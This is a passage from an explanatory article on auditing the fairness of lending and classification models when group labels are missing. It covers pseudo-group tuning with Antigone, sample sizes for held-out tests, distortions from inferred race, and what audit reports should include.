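In one test on the CelebA photographs, the models predicted whether a person was blond, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Men made up 36% of the blond people the selected ordinary model misclassified and 4% of those it classified correctly. That makes α 0.04, β 0.64 and the constant 0.32. A candidate with a true equal opportunity gap of 0.30 would appear to have a gap of about 0.10, and one with a true gap of 0.20 would appear to have a gap of about 0.06. This ranks the candidates correctly but makes both gaps look far too small. Because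 a lender without S does not know the constant, it cannot use this method to check whether a model meets a limit on the gap.

### How well Antigone chose

Veldanda and colleagues used Antigone to tune several existing methods, including JTT ("just train twice"). JTT trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains again with extra copies of the examples it misclassified. The table compares models chosen using Antigone with those chosen using true sex labels, with Antigone's result first in each cell. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and hair colour. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

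| Validation accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 to 95 | 15.0 / 14.9 | 30.1 / 30.4 | 59.0 / 62.1 |
| 92 to 93 | 11.1 / 11.2 | 20.2 / 16.9 | 68.1 / 72.5 |
| 90 to 91 | 8.3 / 8.4 | 13.1 / 6.8 | 63.1 / 78.6 |

Antigone's choices were a large improvement on an ordinary model, which had gaps of 18.6 and 46.4 points and a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. The demographic parity results are almost identical to those with true sex, but this may reveal little about the pseudo-groups, since setting the accuracy range may already have determined most of the gap. On the other two measures, Antigone fell further behind the results with true sex as the researchers accepted lower accuracy in return for fairness.

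Antigone also helped ARL, the adversarial reweighting method, which its developers tune for overall accuracy. On the Adult data, at a validation accuracy of 84% to 84.5%, ARL's demographic parity gap was 18.4 points with its usual tuning, 15.6 when tuned with Antigone and 15.3 when tuned with the true sex labels. None of the methods in these tests trains on a penalty for the gap between groups, so there is no direct evidence of how well Antigone would choose λ in a mixed loss.

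### When the ranking fails

The pseudo-groups come from one model's mistakes, and other models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Errors in the pseudo-group labels are therefore related to the candidate models' decisions, which breaks the assumption behind the ranking.

Suppose 200 applicants would repay, 100 from each group. An ordinary model approves 90 from group 0 and 60 from group 1, so the pseudo-advantaged set has 150 people and the other set has 50. Two candidate models each approve 180 of the 200.

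| | Group 0 | Group 1 | True gap | Pseudo-advantaged | Pseudo-disadvantaged | Pseudo-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0 | 150 of 150 | 30 of 50 | −0.40 |
| Candidate B | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 | −0.20 | 140 of 150 | 40 of 50 | −0.13 |

Antigone would select candidate B, even though candidate A is perfectly fair. A scores poorly on Antigone's measure because it still refuses 20 people whom the ordinary model refused, while B spreads its refusals over both sets.

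Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge that the errors can depend on the person, and do not claim that the theoretical guarantee holds for their method, Antigone. They compared Antigone with tuning on labels that contained purely random errors. The parity and equal opportunity gaps were mostly similar, but the highest worst-group accuracy was 66.7% with Antigone and 73.9% with random errors.

The pseudo-groups also become less informative as the ordinary model becomes fairer. When the researchers raised the minority's share of each hair-colour class from 5% to 50%, the constant fell from 0.54 to 0.28 among blond people and from 0.41 to 0.15 among the rest. At 0.15, a true gap of 0.10 shows up as 0.015, which sampling error can easily hide.

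In lending, the ordinary model errs by refusing applicants who would repay and approving applicants who would default. Demographic parity counts repayers and defaulters together, so the pseudo-disadvantaged set would mix applicants the model treated too harshly with those it treated too generously.

### Testing on people kept out of training

An attribute predictor can also rank models wrongly. In the two-neighbourhood example, the weighted estimate of the gap is lower for the late model than for the early one, although the late model's true gap is larger. A low estimate at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of fairness. A second predictor built from the same features would have the same problem. The check matters more because fairness-aware training often improves little on ordinary training, according to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra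 and Basu, 2026).

A better check uses people whose attribute the lender has recorded and whom it has used for nothing else. The lender should set them aside at random before it fits π, trains the model or chooses λ. Once the model and cut-off are final, it runs the model on these people and compares the groups' actual approval rates. If the model fails and the lender trains another, it needs to test that one on new people, because it has used the first set to choose a model.

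Fairness checks should also run the model in the numerical format it will use after deployment. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested whether pass-or-fail fairness verdicts change with numerical settings, such as the precision of a model's calculations. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit of 0.05 changed, but none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

With n₁ people from group 1, n₀ from group 0 and an approval rate of 50% in each, the 95% interval for the gap extends on either side by

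1.96 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₀)

If the lender holds out 1,500 people and 15% belong to group 1, then n₁ is 225, n₀ is 1,275 and the interval is about ±0.07. A measured gap of zero would be consistent with a true gap of 0.07, so this test cannot show that the true gap is within a limit of 0.04.

Narrowing the interval to ±0.04 takes about 4,700 people, but the model would then pass only if the measured gap were exactly zero, so a realistic test needs many more people.

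| People held out | Members of group 1 | 95% interval | What the test can do for a limit of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 225 | ±0.071 | Cannot certify any model |
| 4,700 | 705 | ±0.040 | Certifies only a measured gap of zero |
| 16,000 | 2,400 | ±0.022 | Passes a model with no true gap about 90% of the time |
| 51,500 | 7,725 | ±0.012 | Passes a model with a true gap of 0.02 about 90% of the time |

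The smaller group accounts for most of the uncertainty. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore counts sample size per group. If the lender can choose whom to test, testing 1,200 people from each group gives an interval of ±0.04. A random sample would need about twice as many people in total for the same interval. For equal opportunity, only people who would repay count towards these numbers.

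Very small groups may be impossible to test. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants and refuses all four members of some group. A fair model would do this by chance 6% of the time, so even the most extreme result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for different group sizes and refusal rates.

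A test that cannot certify compliance may still detect a violation. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the serious error, from screening, where a missed violation is. Its certification test sets the false-alarm rate for a group exactly at the limit, the acceptable case that is hardest to tell from a violation. For the 1,500 people, a one-sided 5% test set this way would declare a violation of the 0.04 limit only if the measured gap were about 0.10 or more. A smaller measured gap would leave open whether the true gap exceeds the limit, so the lender should not report it as a pass.

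An outside auditor can run this kind of check without access to the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* finds that, in simulated audits of small classifiers, more data and a larger auditing model improved estimates of the gap more than access to the classifier's internal layers did.

### Audits with inferred race

When race isn't recorded, an auditor may have to infer it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tests the effect of doing so on data for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race. The researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same sex and age group in the same ZIP code. They then estimated racial gaps in premiums twice, once using self-reported race and once using the most likely race based on surname, first name and address.

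Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters, based on reported race. The gap was $3.42 when race was inferred, an overstatement of 29%.

Mislabelling alone would have had the opposite effect. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white, while 11% of those labelled white were Black. If premiums had differed only by reported race, people labelled Black would have averaged $2.08 above the white baseline and people labelled white $0.37 above it, shrinking the gap to $1.71.

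It grew because the labelling errors were related to premiums. The method makes more errors in ZIP codes where one race predominates, and some of the remaining errors were also correlated with premiums. For example, if a white voter lives in a mostly Black ZIP code with high premiums, the method may count the voter's high premium as a Black voter's.

The direction of the error varied by group. Inferred race understated the gap for Asian voters ($1.77 instead of $2.04) and for Hispanic voters ($3.32 instead of $3.55). Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the error, since the gap for Black voters was still $2.27 with inferred race but $1.74 with reported race. Premiums in this dataset vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so errors linked to location probably matter more here than they would for prices based on individual records.

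### Bounds from separate datasets

Another option is to report the range of gaps that two separate datasets allow, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou do. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) finds this range by listing possible combinations of the two datasets, such as a bank's records and a census, and calculating the gap for each. With three yes/no variables, a combination consists of eight probabilities. The data leave two of these free, and the program tries 100 values of each.

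The true gap fell within the range in all 25,000 simulations, but the range was 0.57 wide on average, four times as wide as the interval from 1,500 held-out people. The average of all the possible gaps was almost unbiased across the simulations, but its error had a standard deviation of 0.15, so it is not a precise estimate for any one bank.

Even a wide range can be enough to answer some questions. On the Adult data, every possible ratio between the sexes' rates of positive predictions was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But the calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the researchers tested it with only three.

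### Reporting an audit with missing group data

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how much missing group labels change an audit's recommendation. The audits compared five training methods on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. Hiding some or all of the group labels from training changed the recommended method in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it more often, in 53.8% of cases. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the 53.8% reflects differences between samples as well as randomness in training.

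Tomar kept the true group labels to evaluate the models and choose between them. The result therefore applies to a lender that lacks S in training but has it for testing. It does not show that an audit works without group data.

Based on these tests, Tomar proposes nine items that an audit report should include:

- On what the audit compared: all the candidate models, the rule for choosing between them, and any candidates that make identical predictions.
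- On how far to trust the comparison: how much the result changes between reruns with complete labels, how many labels were available, and whether some groups were more likely to lack them.
- On who bears the cost: gaps for combinations of attributes such as race and sex, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is and how often it changes between reruns.

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, already requires published audits to state how many people's demographic category is unknown. A lender that relies on estimated groups should also name the estimator and the source of its auxiliary set, because both affect the size and direction of the error.

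### Signs of trouble

| Sign | What it points to | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated gap falls but the held-out gap does not | Training has exploited errors in π, the quantifier is out of date, or average scores are equal while decisions are not | Refit π on all of the model's inputs, refit the quantifier, and calculate the estimate from decisions |
| The model approves or refuses almost everyone | λ is too large, or the lender chose it on fairness alone | Compare accuracy with that of a constant decision, and reduce λ |
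| The gap returns after deployment | The applicants have changed, or the lender has changed the model, cut-off or numerical format | Record S for a new sample of applicants and repeat the held-out test |
| True outcomes are missing for refused applicants | The lender cannot measure equal opportunity from its own records | Approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and record whether they repay |

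The first sign can be a false alarm, because the held-out gap can easily be off by 0.05 with 1,500 people. The lender can measure a change in the gap more precisely than the gap itself by running both models on the same people. If the models disagree on 10% of those people, the interval for the change is about ±0.045. The lender should use a separate labelled set for these comparisons and save the final test set for the finished model.

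Missing outcomes can make an unfair model look fair. Suppose 60 people in each group would repay, and the lender approves 54 of them in group 0 and 30 in group 1. The true equal opportunity gap is −0.40. But the lender has repayment records only for people it approved, so the approval rate among borrowers recorded as repaying is 100% in both groups, and the measured gap is zero.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) fills in missing outcomes by predicting them from the model's score and other recorded information, separately for each group. In two audits of medical data, this roughly halved the variance of the estimates, which makes the interval about 30% narrower. The method assumes that outcomes are missing completely at random, as when a hospital has doctors label only a random sample of records. A lender's missing outcomes depend on its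 own decisions, so it would first need the random approvals in the table. If it randomly approves one in twenty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each approved applicant has to count as twenty people, and the estimate will be noisy until many such loans have been repaid or defaulted on.
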